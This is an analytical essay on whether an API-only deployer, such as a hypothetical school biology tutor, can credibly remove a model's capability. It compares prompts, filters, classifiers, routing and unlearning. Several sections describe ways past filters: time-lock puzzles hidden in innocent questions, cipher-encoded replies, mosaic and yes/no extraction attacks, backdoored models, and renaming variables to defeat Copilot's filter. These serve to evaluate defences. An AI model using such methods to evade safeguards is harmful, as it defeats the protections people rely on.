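# Can a deployer without access to a model's weights credibly remove a capability?

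## What a deployer controls and what removal means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve its output. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and most of them keep the weights on their own computers. Other companies pay to send text to these models and get replies through an application programming interface (API), without seeing the weights. The provider is the company that holds the weights and runs the model. A deployer is a company that sells a product built on the model, though statutes define both terms in their own ways.

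The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model and a system. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chatbot made from a general-purpose model, content filters and a user interface. A deployer with only API access builds the system but not the model.

A hypothetical company sells secondary schools a biology tutor that runs on a hosted model. A school district asks what would happen if a pupil tried to learn how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The company would like to answer that its tutor "cannot" help with hazardous biology.

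That word may be inaccurate, because the model behind the tutor may well have the capability. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI treats the Sol, Terra and Luna models as High capability in biological and chemical risk, a grade in its own scheme for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else.

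### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a pupil asks how influenza viruses get into cells. The company's software first adds a system prompt, which is text the company wrote to go with every question. The company might use it to tell the model to keep to the school syllabus and to decline anything about making pathogens more dangerous. An input filter then checks the question and can block it before it reaches the model. If the question passes, the software searches a store of textbook chapters and attaches the passages that match, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The company chooses what goes into the store and which passages the software may attach to a question.

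The whole bundle then goes to the API, where the provider runs its own checks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 come with classifiers, automated safety checks that run on every request. They cover the model's entire input, including files and search results, so a textbook passage on toxins could trigger a block even when the pupil's question was harmless.

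The provider also decides how much authority a system prompt has. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small group of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override and a larger group of defaults that they can change, so the tutoring company can adjust only the defaults. How reliably the model follows its instructions depends on the provider's training.

The provider may also filter the model's reply, as Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The text then returns to the company, which can run its own output filter before the pupil reads anything.

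| Step | What the tutoring company controls | What only the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its wording | The rules that outrank it, and the training that makes the model follow it |
| Input filter | Its own filter on the pupil's question | A second filter on everything the company sends |
| Retrieved documents | The store, and which passages go in | Whether a passage triggers a block |
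| Model | Which model to pay for | The weights |
| Output filter | Its own filter on the returned text | An earlier filter on the raw reply |
| Reply | What the pupil finally reads | Nothing further |

A deployer can often tell when a provider's filter has acted. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the deployer's software receives a normal response marked as a refusal and labelled with the policy area, and the deployer can have another Claude model take the request instead. On Azure, a blocked prompt produces an error, and a blocked reply carries a marker.

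Some gaps in a provider's filter are easy to miss. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the deployer finds out only by checking the results for an error message. The filter's main categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. There is no separate category for hazardous biology; the closest is violence, whose description includes weapons. A tutoring company that relied on the filter to back its promise would be depending on a tool built mostly for other purposes.

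The provider's half of the path also changes without the deployer doing anything. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It became much easier to learn about biology in an educational setting, but the classifier still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The update reached Anthropic's own platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, so for a while two deployers could buy the same model with different filters. The change was presumably welcome for a biology tutor, but it also meant that any safety test run before August had tested a system that no longer existed.

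### Controls around the model and changes to the model

The tutoring company has four controls of its own. Prompting adds instructions to the model's input and depends on the model to follow them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls such mechanisms generally imprecise. A filter blocks or rewrites text that matches a rule, which can be as simple as a list of forbidden terms. A classifier is a trained model that scores a request or a reply. It can catch a meaning that a word list would miss, but it also flags some text it should allow and misses some it should flag. Retrieval gating controls which documents can enter the model's input.

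Deployers can combine these parts into fairly elaborate systems. *CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for customers who get only finished replies from the API. It starts with two identical small models, freezes one, and trains the other to diverge from it on questions about the unwanted material while staying close to it on everything else. The gap between the two models gives each new question a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the frozen small model answers; otherwise the question goes to the large hosted model. This routing reduced accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to 25.68%, about what guessing would achieve, without changing the large model's weights.

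The alternatives all need the weights. The most thorough is to leave the unwanted material out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, which researchers often call the "gold standard" and which is usually too expensive to repeat on request. Cheaper methods go under the name of unlearning and alter a model that already exists. In gradient ascent, the commonest starting point, the developer runs training in reverse on a forget set (the material to lose), so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. Done alone, this tends to wreck the model. Developers therefore usually add a second term for a retain set (the material to keep) and minimise the sum

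total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss,

where λ sets how heavily the retained material counts. Other methods subtract from the weights a direction associated with the unwanted material, or push the model's internal representations of it towards random values.

### Suppression and removal

Researchers have used "unlearning" for two different achievements, which causes much of the confusion over what deployers can promise. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by their goal. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the material. Suppression-intended methods, which include prompts and retrieval-based methods, restrict the output so that the model behaves as if it had forgotten the material, though it may still encode it. Xie and colleagues in effect classify their own method as suppression, since they say it reduces exposure at the service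 interface and does not erase anything from the target model.

Ren and colleagues also class as suppression several methods that change a model's weights, such as fine-tuning it (training it further) to say "I don't know" about a subject. In their view, removal inevitably requires changing the weights, because they store the knowledge. But changing the weights may not be enough to remove it, and they point to a growing body of work suggesting that many removal methods behave like suppression in practice.

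The usual formal definition of unlearning does little to distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. Ren and colleagues state the goal as bringing a model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the forget set. Because this definition doesn't mention weights, a well-chosen prompt or filter could meet it on every question anyone tests.

Removing data does not necessarily remove an ability. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer can find a particular paper on designing viruses and leave it out of the training data. The knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule cannot be deleted in the same way, because a model may piece it together from many harmless sources. Similarly, an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman can still produce something that looks like Spiderman. The tutoring company's promise is about an ability,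 so keeping the promise would require a model that no longer has that ability, even when someone tries hard to bring it out.

A provider that holds the weights may still choose not to remove a capability. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a hazardous biology request, the request usually goes to a weaker model, which is the same basic design as the routing method of Xie and colleagues. For commercial and scientific reasons, Anthropic wants to offer the same abilities to professional biologists through trusted access, so it has to keep them in the weights.

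Suppression also leaves knowledge of the subject elsewhere in the system. Bogen and colleagues note that an output filter able to recognise Spiderman has most likely learned from pictures of Spiderman. A classifier that can tell dangerous virology from a homework question must have learned something about dangerous virology.

### What the company could be claiming

*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering text, image and audio models, considers people who have only API access and so cannot inspect the weights or verify how the underlying model has changed. Feng and colleagues ask them to state whether they are claiming deployment-time suppression, robust access control, or evidence of distributional removal, and warn that unlearning otherwise risks becoming filtering that nobody can audit.

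Deployment-time suppression is a claim about the product as it runs. The tutoring company would be saying that, with its prompt and filters switched on, the tutor gave no hazardous help on a stated set of questions. The survey's notation makes this fairly exact. Give each question x and reply y a score h(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how far the forbidden content is present. The risk is then

R = the average of h(x, y) over standard questions about the target,

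and the claim is that R is small. Reworded questions are outside it.

Robust access control takes in the rewording. The company would declare a range of ways in which someone might disguise a question, such as paraphrase, translation or a fictional frame, and would claim that the tutor holds up under the worst of them:

R_robust = the largest value that R takes under any declared way of transforming the questions.

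The model still has the ability, and the company is claiming only that its restrictions keep users from reaching it. That claim is only as useful as its description of the attacks the restrictions withstand. "Our tutor resists jailbreaks" describes none, so nobody can check it. If the company stated the kinds of disguised requests covered, the number of attempts and the failure rate, a school district could have the claim tested.

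A language model assigns probabilities to possible replies. Distributional removal means that hazardous replies have dropped out of the underlying model's distribution, however anyone prompts it. Feng and colleagues say nobody should claim this for an API-only method without recovery-oriented evidence, meaning evidence from serious attempts to get the material back.

The tutoring company could begin such attempts by switching off its own prompt and filters and questioning the hosted model directly. The provider's classifiers would still be running, though, and a blocked request can look the same in a test score as a lack of knowledge. The refusal labels that Anthropic now returns help a little, since they let a tester distinguish requests the classifier blocked from questions the model got wrong.

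"Our tutor cannot help with hazardous biology" is compatible with all three claims. I suspect most school districts would hear the last.

### Who the claim has to hold against

Most of the tutor's users are pupils revising for an exam. They have no interest in hazardous biology, but might come across it by accident when they ask how vaccines work or why one strain of influenza spreads faster than another. Keeping them away from dangerous material is not hard unless the lessons must also remain useful. A filter as broad as the one Fable 5 launched with would make the tutor bad at teaching biology.

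A curious pupil is a different case. After reading about a laboratory accident, the pupil asks outright how to make a virus more contagious. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) build *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* around such a user, whom they call "honest but curious". This user may ask about the forbidden material but does not craft jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat the safeguards) or adjust later questions based on earlier replies. Thaker and colleagues argue that when people can reach a model only through an API, its outputs are what matter, and prompts or filters could in principle protect those as well as fine-tuning could. That seems right to me for the curious pupil, but the argument depends on the pupil giving up after the first refusal, or at least not learning from it.

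Each block gives an adaptive attacker some information about where the filter's edge lies, which the attacker can use to get around it on the next attempt. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and on a tutoring site the natural disguise is homework. Feng and colleagues include the ways an attacker might ask in the range of questions that a robustness claim has to cover. They add that the success rate of attacks may fall only because the set of attacks tested was narrow.

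An attacker also doesn't have to go through the tutor. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every query passes through the routing layer, and all of the tutoring company's own controls rely on the same assumption. Someone who stole the company's API key could send questions straight to the hosted model, where only the provider's safeguards would apply.

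## What proofs say about filters outside the model

A school district might accept that the model behind the biology tutor still has dangerous knowledge, and ask for a perfect filter instead. Several groups of computer scientists have studied whether such a filter can exist. Their theorems are about idealised filters and models, so how far they apply to a real tutor depends on their assumptions.

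*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a filter as a function that returns permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with permitted text, such as a refusal. A syntactic rule restricts the form of a text and might ban every phrase on a list. A semantic rule restricts its meaning and might ban explanations of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A program can enforce the list by comparing characters, but to enforce the ban on explanations it has to work out what a reply means.

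### Why judging meaning can be impossible

Filters face their clearest obstacle when the reply is a computer program. In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always tell whether such a program deletes files could also always tell whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do that. Mathematicians call such questions undecidable.

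Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to models that write code, and show that no filter can block all malware and pass every other program. Questions can raise the same difficulty, because a user can give the model a small program to run on part of the input, and in general a filter can't learn the result without running the program.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden reply and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which replies are forbidden. The main step in the proof is that a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm. If there is no such algorithm, any filter that blocks every forbidden reply must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

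This result shows less about the biology tutor because hosted models have a maximum reply length. The number of possible replies is therefore finite, and in principle an enormous list could sort them all correctly. Amer and colleagues accept this but add that no general procedure can produce the right list for every length.

The theorem also applies only if the forbidden category is undecidable, and none of these proofs shows that hazardous biology is. Amer and colleagues prove a version for messages that lead a reader to cause harm, but they assume a reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which no human can do. They warn that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. The undecidability results are therefore a more direct problem for a company selling a coding assistant than for one selling a biology tutor.

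### Disguised answers and divided answers

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, which does work for replies of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. Suppose a user can tell the model to apply any reversible substitution to its reply, and the filter has no information about which substitution the user chose. Any innocent sentence could then be a forbidden one in code. For example, "Plant cells have walls" might stand for a step in a dangerous procedure. The filter cannot rule this out for any sentence, so it must either forbid everything or permit everything.

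This is consistent with the finite list that Amer and colleagues allow, because the two groups define forbidden text differently. Amer and colleagues forbid a fixed set of replies. For Glukhov and colleagues, whether a text is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode.

The codebook is the weak point, because a code in which a sentence about cell walls stands for a dangerous step is useless to a pupil who doesn't already know that step. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real attackers would usually need a general-purpose cipher instead. They describe how a user and a model could use a standard protocol to agree on a secret key in full view of the filter, then exchange encrypted text. But ordinary encrypted text looks like gibberish, and a tutoring company could block it without making its lessons worse.

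The result is also limited to filters that check only the reply. The tutoring company can check the pupil's question as well, including any instruction to encode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict impossibility result does not extend to filters that check the question and reply together, though such filters would still face undecidable problems.

A user can also assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones without any code. Suppose the tutor must not write pupils' homework essays. A pupil asks in one conversation for a paragraph on how leaves absorb light, in another for a paragraph on how plants make sugar, and in a third for a paragraph on why animals depend on plants. Each reply is ordinary teaching, but the pupil pastes the three together into an essay. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A filter that checks each conversation separately cannot determine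 what the pupil will do with the pieces.

In the extreme case, the tutor is allowed only two replies, "yes" and "no". Suppose it must not reveal that the answer to a quiz question is "mitochondrion". The pupil asks whether the first letter is in the first half of the alphabet, then keeps halving what is left. Five questions are enough to identify any letter, so 65 are enough for all 13 letters. Glukhov and colleagues describe the same attack using the ones and zeros that computers use to store text. They conclude that a filter on replies is safe against this attack only if the filter permits a single reply.

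They acknowledge that both versions have limits. To assemble an answer from parts, the user must know how the parts fit together. Having the letters of the alphabet, for example, isn't enough to write out an unknown recipe. The yes-or-no version avoids that problem, but it requires a model that will work out the forbidden answer and report on it accurately, piece by piece. In 2023 they expected GPT-4 to struggle with this and later models to manage it. This version also requires an input filter that lets such questions through.

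A deployer has some defence, because the argument depends on nobody linking one conversation to the next. A company whose pupils log in could link them, and 65 questions about the letters of one word would be fairly conspicuous, although three requests for paragraphs about plants would not. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, rather than waiting for a better classifier.

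### Filters that have less time than the model

Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect, since a large one would add delay and cost. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference in size. The attack uses a time-lock puzzle, introduced in 1996, which is quick to make and slow to solve.

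In a toy version of the puzzle, the maker picks two prime numbers, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, along with a starting number, 2. The solver must square the number ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16, which is the answer. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024, but the maker can use a shortcut because the powers of 2 in this arithmetic repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. The maker replaces 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 60, which is 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a huge number of squarings, the shortcut is still fast, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

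The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The attacker then uses a language model to hide the string in an ordinary question, perhaps about photosynthesis. The model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, but here the string determines the picks. A program built for this method can recover the string from the question. The target model does so, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this question from a genuine one about photosynthesis.

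The theorem on prompt filters shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent questions, there is a model and a way of generating harmful questions for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful questions from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, both exist. Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

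"Significantly faster" can mean a very large gap. If the puzzle takes t steps, the proof covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a million-step puzzle would be guaranteed to defeat only filters limited to roughly a thousand steps. Ball and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama Guard 4, a widely available filter model, has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. The theorem can't be used to determine whether that gap is wide enough.

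The theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in such a filter, since its owner could use it in place of the model and would still have to make the filter safe. But a deployer like the tutoring company might still find it worthwhile to pay for a second hosted model of the same size to check every question, at perhaps twice the cost.

The model in the proof is also specially constructed, with the unlocking routine built in. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, concedes that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argues that someone who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains. It also notes that real models can decode simple ciphers, and reports experiments in which encoded requests usually got past two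 real filters more often than plain ones did.

The earlier version also includes theorems about stronger filters. In these, the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it. No filter with a realistic amount of computing power can then detect the harmful questions, even if it has more computing power than the model. But these results apply only if somebody built the model to cooperate with attackers, so they matter mainly to a deployer who suspects a back door.

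#### Filters on the reply

A deployer is better protected if it checks replies as well as prompts. In the attack on prompt filters, the model answers the hidden request openly, so its reply still has to pass the output filter.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, a specially constructed model hides harmful content inside an ordinary-looking reply, locked with a puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve. The proof also uses a specially constructed measure of harm, which counts a reply as harmful because of the content inside the puzzle, even though only someone outside the system has time to unlock it.

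Ball and colleagues say that when harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain clients. Dangerous instructions that a pupil can read and follow are different, because a filter can read the same words. The filter may still misjudge them, but not because of the puzzle.

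A filter that rewrites suspicious questions instead of blocking them faces the same difficulty. Ball and colleagues connect this approach to watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text. If a watermark can survive a certain range of edits, a filter limited to those edits cannot neutralize a harmful question that carries the watermark.

#### What access to the weights would add

Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter designed outside the model's internals can achieve safety. Black-box access, which is all a deployer has, "will not suffice". They want government auditors to have access to the weights.

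The theorems show that nobody can certify a fast filter for every possible model without knowing what is inside the model. They don't show that the filters around any particular tutor fail, or that access to the weights would be enough. The formal version of the prompt theorem limits only the filter's running time, so a filter whose designer had read the weights and found the unlocking routine would still be too slow to run that routine on every question. A provider's lightweight classifiers therefore face the same limit as a deployer's, but the provider can also search the model for such a routine and try to train it out.

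### When training only makes harm less likely

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider the provider's training as well as filters. Much safety training makes bad replies less likely without making them impossible. Dutt et al. call such training support-preserving, because every reply that was possible before it is still possible afterwards.

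The first theorem follows almost directly from that definition. If a model gives a harmful reply to a question one time in 100, and training makes such replies a thousand times rarer, the model still gives one in every 100,000 replies. Repeating the training lowers the rate further but never to zero, so a provider who has only discouraged a behaviour cannot claim to have eliminated it. The theorem is a weak guide to practical safety, though, because a chance of one in a trillion would also satisfy it.

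Another theorem resembles the work of Ball and colleagues. If one-way functions exist, then for some specially constructed models no efficient black-box filter can come arbitrarily close to an ideal one, which would delete the harmful replies and leave the rest in their original proportions. What is new is a theorem about filters that learn about a model through a limited number of statistical queries. For some categories of harm, the remaining harm is at least of the order of

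d / m,

where m is the number of queries and d measures how complicated the harmful category is. Halving this minimum would take twice as many queries.

Dutt and colleagues give only proof sketches, and their claim that every filter with a limited number of queries leaves some harm behind is too strong as stated. A filter that refuses every request needs no queries and leaves no harm. The minimum of d / m has the same problem unless the filter must also answer harmless questions. Their comparison with an ideal filter avoids the problem, because a filter that refuses everything is very far from ideal.

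They also ran experiments in which filters chose among several replies from real models. With one filter on a small Llama model, the share of harmful replies fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. They interpret the flattening as a "harm floor". This is weak evidence for a permanent minimum, because they identified harmful replies by keywords and a curve that levels off at 64 queries could fall again with a better filter.

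### What a filter can guarantee

None of these proofs shows what share of attacks would get past a particular product. Amer and colleagues explain why undecidability cannot set a minimum error rate for ordinary use. For any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and very rarely blocks anything permitted. Such a filter can list enough of the common permitted replies and block everything else, although no single method can produce that list for every policy.

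Attackers do not follow the ordinary pattern. Amer and colleagues write the expected loss from each use of a system as at least

α × σ × λ,

where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss a success would cause. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and half of those attackers succeed. The tutor then gives a forbidden reply about once in every 20,000 conversations, even if its filter never makes a mistake about homework. Only attack tests can show what σ is for a real product.

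An exact-match filter can guarantee that specific text never reaches the user. Suppose the tutoring company lists certain strings and its software checks every reply for them before the pupil can read it. Amer and colleagues note that a very simple program can do this without error in one pass, taking one step per character. The guarantee holds however cleverly the pupil asks and however capable the model is, but only if every reply is checked, so the software must withhold replies whenever the check is down. The company could then truthfully promise that no sentence from a particular hazardous paper will appear word for word in a reply, though not that the paper's method won't appear in other words.

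*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that infinitely many computer programs share any given kind of dangerous behaviour, so a finite blacklist always misses some, however long it is.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code over about 150 characters. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested this filter on a well-known function from the video game Quake. When they typed the opening lines, Copilot stopped before completing the function. When they changed the variable names to French, it wrote out the rest with French names. Putting a comment symbol at the start of each line also got past the filter.

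Ippolito and colleagues then built a stricter filter for models whose training data was public. They listed every run of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that occurred at least ten times in the data. Before the model added a token, their software checked whether it would complete a listed run and, if so, made the model choose another. The check used a compact form of the list, which sometimes flagged unlisted runs but never missed a listed one.

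Only someone who controls how the model chooses its tokens can filter this way. A deployer can check the finished reply and ask for another, but usually doesn't have the provider's training data to compare it against.

Even this filter did not stop the models from reproducing memorised text. When it blocked the exact words, they often produced close copies without being prompted to. These copies differed from the original by a spelling mistake, a change of spacing or "&" in place of "and".

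## Benchmark comparisons of prompts and filters with fine-tuning

The proofs don't show how well an ordinary prompt or filter works on ordinary questions. Researchers have measured this by testing prompts and filters on the same unlearning benchmarks as methods that edit a model's weights. Thaker and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2024, using models that are now old.

Their hardest benchmark was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions test expert knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Guessing scores about 25%, so a model that has lost this knowledge should score about the same. Its score on MMLU, a general exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, should not change.

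The weight-editing method in the comparison was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains the model to minimise

‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖²,

where h is the model's internal state at one layer, h₀ is the same state before editing, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term scrambles what the later layers receive when the model reads hazardous text. The second keeps harmless text close to normal.

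### A sentence, a filter and an edited model

Thaker and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The prompt cut biology accuracy from 63.7% to 48.7%. A filter cut it to 47.5%, and fine-tuning with RMU cut it to 31.2%.

The prompt's score is hard to interpret. A model that recognised every hazardous question and obeyed the prompt perfectly would score 0%, but it would need to know the right answers to avoid them. The 48.7% score therefore reflects how often the model failed to follow the instruction and shows little about what it knew.

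The filter was a small model, Llama 2 7B, which checked each question before the main model answered. It first checked whether the question involved topics such as biology or computer science, and then whether it would suit a general college exam in those subjects. If a question was on topic but unsuitable, the software instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer. The filter had no list of dangerous topics. It worked because WMDP's questions are at expert level and the harmless comparison questions are not, so it would do little to stop a dangerous question in simple language.

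Thaker and colleagues had to filter the question because a WMDP answer is a single letter. A reply of "C" looks the same whether the question was about photosynthesis or a pathogen, so a filter that checks only the output can't tell which replies to block. The biology tutor usually writes paragraphs, but a pupil could ask it to reply with only a letter, and its filter would then have to check the question too.

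The prompt also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 46.1%, and accuracy on college biology from 68.1% to 54.9%. With the filter, these were 56.6% and 66.7%. RMU kept overall MMLU accuracy at 57.1% but lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would achieve. With the filter, virology accuracy was 48.2%. Given these results, a company that teaches biology might prefer the filter even if it could edit the weights.

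Prompts can hurt a model's performance on tasks unrelated to the forbidden subject. In another test, Thaker and colleagues told Llama 2 7B to behave as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%. A version fine-tuned to forget the books scored 55.7%. The prompted model also revealed some answers. When asked about a potion that lets the drinker look like someone else, it said it had not heard of it and then named Polyjuice Potion. GPT-4 followed the same prompt much better and showed less familiarity with the books than any of the fine-tuned Llama 2 models.

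A trained classifier came closer to RMU. Thaker and colleagues first trained one on the scientific articles supplied with WMDP, but it classified the test questions no better than chance, possibly because articles look different from exam questions. They then trained it on half of the test questions. On the other half, biology accuracy fell to 31.7%, almost the same as with RMU, though cybersecurity accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 28.2% for RMU. A deployer could hope for a similar result only if it had many labelled examples resembling the questions its users would ask.

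### Forgetting invented authors

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% (2, 10 or 20 authors). Because the authors don't exist, they can also train a comparison model that has never encountered the ones to be forgotten.

Thaker and colleagues found that a one-line prompt didn't change the model's responses at all, but output filters did far better. When GPT-4 checked each reply for information about a list of authors to be forgotten, it caught 92.2% to 97.5% of the questions about them, and the system still answered more than 99% of the other questions correctly. A simple search for the authors' names caught 92% to 100%, with no loss on the other questions.

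The choice of judge made a large difference. When Llama 2 7B did the same job as GPT-4, it caught 92.5% of the questions about the 20 authors, but the system answered only 21.2% of the remaining questions correctly. A filter can score very well on the forget questions by blocking nearly every question.

The name search succeeded because almost every TOFU question contains exactly one author's name. Hazardous biology has no such label, and dangerous biology topics overlap a good deal with a biology syllabus. *FAME* (2025), which presents a multilingual unlearning benchmark, reports that Hu and colleagues later argued that benchmarks give overly optimistic results when they assume a clean separation between what a model should forget and what it should keep.

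The simple filter remains unreliable with newer models. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted it to two more recent models. With Qwen3-14B, the filter refused 47.0% of WMDP biology questions and 28.4% of MMLU questions. With Llama 3 8B, the figures were 39.5% and 14.5%.

Pan and Wang's own filter sorts the forbidden material into topics and has a language model write a plain-English refusal rule for each. The software compares each incoming question numerically with the topics. If the question is close to any of them, a language model reads the nearest rules and decides whether one applies. The filter refused about 96% of the biology questions and 3% of MMLU questions on both models, without changing their weights. A deployer can also read the rules and delete a bad one, which is not possible with a trained classifier.

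### Routing questions away from the hosted model

CBD, the routing method of Xie and colleagues, replaces the question "is this dangerous?" with a measurement. Its two small models are copies of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights that never trained on the forget set. The frozen copy is the reference, and the other, the probe, trains to minimise

forget loss + β × retain drift.

The forget loss here is the ordinary training loss on the forbidden questions and answers, so the probe learns the material instead of unlearning it, but the probe never answers users. The retain drift is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference on everything else.

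Training the probe is difficult when forbidden and permitted questions look alike. One TOFU question asks whether Adib Jarrah's works have become films, and another asks the same about Femi Oluwatoyin. A probe that merely learned the wording would react to both. Xie and colleagues therefore look for small weight changes Δw that

maximise Δwᵀ F_f Δw while keeping Δwᵀ F_r Δw below a limit,

where the matrices F_f and F_r measure how strongly a change in the weights alters the model's output on forget and retain questions. The probe then trains only along the best of these directions. On the largest TOFU forget set, a version with a simpler way of choosing directions caught 3.33% of the target questions. The full version caught 93%.

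Once the probe is ready, both small models process each new question and assign probabilities to the next token at a series of positions. The relevance score is

s(x) = the average of ½[KL(reference‖probe) + KL(probe‖reference)] over those positions.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Xie and colleagues choose the threshold by trying several on labelled examples. A question that scores above the threshold goes to the frozen TinyLlama instead of the hosted model.

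Routing lowered WMDP accuracy from 50.95% to 25.68% and MMLU accuracy from 59.01% to 52.67%. The fine-tuning method that lowered WMDP accuracy most brought it to 26.44%, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 28.96%. Other fine-tuned versions kept MMLU accuracy above 55% but still answered more than 42% of the WMDP questions correctly.

The comparison did not include RMU, however. In Thaker and colleagues' figures, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point, while CBD lowered it by more than six, but RMU left biology accuracy several points above chance. CBD appears to suppress biology accuracy more than RMU does.

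Part of CBD's low score comes from the weakness of its substitute model, TinyLlama. If TinyLlama scores at chance on MMLU, a loss of six points would mean that the router diverted nearly one harmless question in five. A deployer could reduce that loss by sending diverted questions to a better model, but a better model might also answer more of the hazardous questions correctly.

The test may also have been somewhat easy. Xie and colleagues used 600 hazardous samples for training and calibration, then scored the system on the full question sets, so some test questions may have appeared in the training data.

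#### The questions that get through

On TOFU's largest forget set, CBD caught 93% of the target questions and wrongly diverted 3% of the others. About 7% of the target questions would still reach the unchanged model.

Xie and colleagues measured how much of each correct answer's wording appeared in the reply. On the forget questions, the original model scored 91.85 out of 100, a model retrained without them scored 39.90, and CBD scored 38.19. CBD's average is close to the retrained model's, but it doesn't show that any question the router misses goes to the original model, which can recite most of the answers.

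Xie and colleagues compared CBD with other methods, varied its settings and training time, and compared the two ways of choosing directions. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would reword a question after seeing how the last one was handled. If every rewording had an independent 7% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed about 52% of the time. Real rewordings are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a 93% catch rate is weak evidence of protection against a persistent user. CBD does give such a user less feedback than an outright refusal would, since a diverted question still gets a worse answer.

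### What each method needs from the provider

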